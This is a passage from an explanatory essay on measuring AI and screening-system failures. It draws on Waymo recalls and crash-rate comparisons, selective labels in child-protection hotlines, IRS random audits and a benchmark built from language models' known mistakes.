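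Some dangerous mistakes never appear in crash records. In November 2026, Waymo recalled all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles because some had entered closed freeway lanes or failed to stay stopped for police hand signals, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones* describes another recall, issued because cars had driven past ramp-closure signs. A car can do any of these things without hitting anything, so an evaluator also needs records of traffic violations, complaints and staff interventions.

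### Comparing crashes with an expected rate

Human drivers' crash rate can serve as the expected rate for driverless cars, but crashes in the two groups aren't reported in the same way. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) found that Waymo's driverless cars had 68% fewer crashes per mile than people driving in the same places. Companies must report even quite minor crashes, while around half of human drivers' crashes go unreported. The researchers therefore counted only crashes that a person would normally report to the police, which were 22% of the 736 they examined.

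Researchers could calculate a crash rate only for Waymo, because other companies don't publish their mileage. Requiring every company to report it would make the other rates possible to calculate. Waymo's overall figure also averages over large differences between cities. Its crash rate was 76% lower than human drivers' in Phoenix, 35% lower in San Francisco, and 4% higher in Austin, where there were few crashes to count.

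A dispute over school buses shows why counts alone can mislead. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that NHTSA has opened a query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles. In November 2025, Waymo finished installing a software fix meant to stop its cars from passing buses that were picking up or dropping off children. But most of the incidents NHTSA counted in its earlier investigation happened after the fix, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026).

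This is good evidence that the fix did not end the problem, but it doesn't prove that the fix had no effect. If the fix halved the error rate but Waymo's cars met three times as many stopped buses afterwards, 60% of the incidents would still come after the fix. To measure the effect, NHTSA would need to know how many stopped buses the cars met before and after the fix.

### Replaying a crash

It takes judgement to decide whether a good driver could have avoided a collision. Waymo uses a computer model of a sober driver who is always watching the hazard. In *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System*, Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues (2026) tested this model and Waymo's system in simulations of fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona. Of 16 conflicts, Waymo's system avoided a collision in 12 and the model driver in 10. That difference is too small to show which is better,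 and Waymo developed both. But an evaluator can use the model to separate crashes that an attentive driver could have prevented from those that were probably unavoidable.

The look-back therefore works well for driving, but turning a past failure into a test case is harder than in medicine. The 78-year-old woman is having a heart attack whatever an AI system advises, but if new driving software brakes a second earlier, the driver behind may brake earlier too, and the original recording can't show what would have happened next.

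Simulated drivers that react to the car could replace a fixed replay, and tests on a closed track can show whether the simulation is realistic. Before each launch described in its 2022 paper, Waymo repeated about 70 scenarios on a track with soft dummies. Its engineers checked that the simulation produced at least as many collisions as the track tests did, so that the simulation would not make the software look safer than it was.

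### Screening decisions

Organisations that screen for fraud or child abuse usually learn the outcome only for the cases they investigate. This is the same selective labels problem that arises with untested heart patients.

At the US child-protection agency described in *Better Together?* (2025), a hotline worker records a report about a child, and a team discusses it and decides whether to send an investigator. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, the hotline received 83,311 reports about 47,305 children between 2010 and 2014. The data used in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) include more than 800 pieces of information about each report, but they don't show what would have happened if staff had investigated the reports they chose not to.

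The outcome the study used for investigated children, removal from the home within two years, is itself partly the agency's decision. An AI system that predicts removal well may have learned how the agency behaves as much as which children are in danger. Labelling heart attacks by whether the patient received a stent causes a similar problem.

Differences between decision-makers can reveal some missed cases. Suppose two hotline teams are each randomly assigned 10,000 reports. One team investigates 3,000 and finds 600 children who need protection, while the other investigates 5,000 and finds 750. If the investigators apply the same standard to both groups, the first team probably missed about 150 children whom the second would have found. This method can't reveal children whom both teams would have screened out.

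The method also depends on random allocation. *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021) points out that Allegheny County's calls did not reach workers at random, because workers have different shifts and the kinds of call vary with the time. Differences between workers' decisions could therefore reflect the calls they received rather than their judgement. An agency could fix this by allocating calls at random among the staff on duty.

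### Random audits

Tax authorities can go further by investigating people whom nobody suspects. The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) audits about 15,000 randomly chosen tax returns a year for research, sampling some kinds of taxpayer at higher rates than others. *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation* (2022) explains that the IRS uses these audits to estimate total underpayment and to find new kinds of it. The study treats the random sample as a stand-in for all taxpayers, so it can test ways of choosing whom to audit on returns whose correct tax is known.

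Random audits can also show whether a tax authority is auditing the wrong people. *Algorithmic Fairness and Vertical Equity* (2022) found a mismatch between the taxpayers the IRS audited and those who had underpaid. Ordinary audits alone could not have shown this, because they reveal little about people the IRS doesn't suspect. Cost may partly explain the mismatch. The IRS can cheaply check many claims for a tax credit aimed at lower earners by post. In-person audits more often involve people with high incomes, and the number of examiners for these audits fell by 25% to 40% between 2010 and 2019.

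A fraud team could use the same approach to estimate its sensitivity. Suppose it receives a million claims, investigates 20,000 and finds 6,000 frauds. It then audits 2,000 of the other 980,000 claims at random and finds 20 more. That is 1%, which suggests about 9,800 missed frauds in total, so the team's sensitivity is

6,000 ÷ (6,000 + 9,800) = 38%.

With only 20 frauds in the sample, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 28% to 49%. The evaluator can also add these 20 real misses to a test suite without waiting for the fraud to come to light.

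Random audits remove the need for both a later failure and an expected rate. They still miss anything that an auditor can't detect, such as a well-forged receipt. They also burden honest people, which is a common criticism of the IRS programme. The IRS has been doing fewer of them.

Visiting a randomly chosen family unannounced would be far more intrusive than asking for receipts, so a child-protection agency could instead have a second team review a random sample of the reports it screened out, and investigate only those that concern the team. It could also do a look-back, starting with children who later arrive at hospital with serious injuries and checking whether it had screened out earlier reports about them. Doctors' findings don't depend directly on the hotline's decision, though doctors may look harder for abuse in families the agency already knows.

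### Humanity's First Exam

General language models answer questions on almost any subject, and most users never report what happened afterwards. Someone who gets a wrong answer about a contract may not notice for years, and by then may no longer have the conversation. This means evaluators can seldom do a look-back, so developers often start from errors they already know about.

In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) built a test of 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. They collected embarrassing AI mistakes that users had shared on social media, expanded these into 500 trial questions and sorted the skills involved into 23 categories. They then wrote new questions for the test and kept only those that at least one of five models got wrong at least once in four attempts. Each question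 also had to be simple, familiar and surprising for a model to fail. The final questions are grouped into families of four closely related questions.

The best five of the 18 models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. When Kelly and colleagues required consistent success across repeated attempts and the related questions, the average fell to 86%. Some of this drop is expected, because a model that is right 97% of the time, with independent errors, has only an 89% chance of getting four answers in a row right. The stricter score is still more useful to someone who needs a model to do the same task correctly every day. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, so improving it would probably help most.

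Families of related questions also work well in other tests. Like the edited heart attack vignettes, they show whether a model can handle a small change. A test built from known errors is also cheap and quick to expand. Google DeepMind is offering $50,000 in prizes to people who find more tasks that leading models fail, as Rojas (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*.

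But such a test can't show how often models fail in ordinary use or how much harm the failures do. Like malpractice claims, social media posts favour errors that are easy to prove, such as a wrong count of mugs. Requiring failures to be surprising strengthens this bias. A plausible but wrong summary of a contract would not qualify, even though people are more likely to act on it than on an absurd answer.

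Choosing questions that models get wrong also tends to collect faulty questions. In *From Small to Large* (2026), all 12 models tested got the same 107 medical questions wrong. The paper reproduces three of them. One refers to a missing figure, another has a garbled correct option, and on the third every model chose the same alternative to the official answer. No clinician has reviewed them. In a hypothetical test of 1,000 questions, if 2% have a wrong official answer and a model gets 97% of the others right, about 20 of its 49 apparent errors will be faults in the test. This should be less likely in Humanity's First Exam, because people can solve its questions easily.

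A test built from real harm captures failures that matter to people, including some that no test writer would have thought of. But it can include only harm that somebody noticed and traced to the model, so it will be smaller than a test built by searching for errors, and it will lag behind new products. The two kinds of test are best kept in separate strata, because a single average would mix errors that someone searched for with errors that harmed people.

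An evaluator can do a real look-back on a general model by choosing one use that leaves good records. Software is promising because programmers keep a history of every change. When a team fixes a security flaw, the evaluator can trace the flaw to the code that introduced it and check whether a model wrote that code. The rate of flaws in code that people wrote for the same project can serve as the expected rate, provided the tasks were similar. For uses without such records, experts could check a random sample of ordinary conversations, as the IRS does with tax returns.

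### Failures without agreed categories

A sceptic might object that the method depends on agreed names and criteria, which most other fields lack. Doctors have them for diseases, so they can agree that a patient had a heart attack and that her symptoms were unusual for it. Many AI failures have no such names. Parashar and Fan note that even in driving, testers have no agreed definition of coverage, which makes it hard to say when a test suite has enough kinds of scenario.

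Medical categories are less settled than this suggests, since doctors have redefined the heart attack and studies differ on which presentations are atypical. More importantly, a look-back needs only an agreed outcome. An evaluator can start with an outcome people can recognise, such as a collision, a false tax return or a security flaw, and sort the cases into categories afterwards. Kelly and colleagues did this with language models' mistakes, and Harada and colleagues did something similar with published definitions of atypical presentations.

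Categories made this way will miss failures that nobody noticed, though an evaluator can add categories as random audits turn up new kinds of failure. Some categories can also be hard to fill. Humanity's First Exam has questions in only 20 of its 23 categories, but its developers list the empty ones too, such as reasoning by analogy, so readers can at least see what is missing.

The reply is much weaker when people disagree about the outcome. If a model advises someone to leave a marriage, no later event will prove the advice right or wrong. A panel could judge the conversation and record its votes, as with a disputed diagnosis, but the count of "missed cases" would depend on who sat on the panel.
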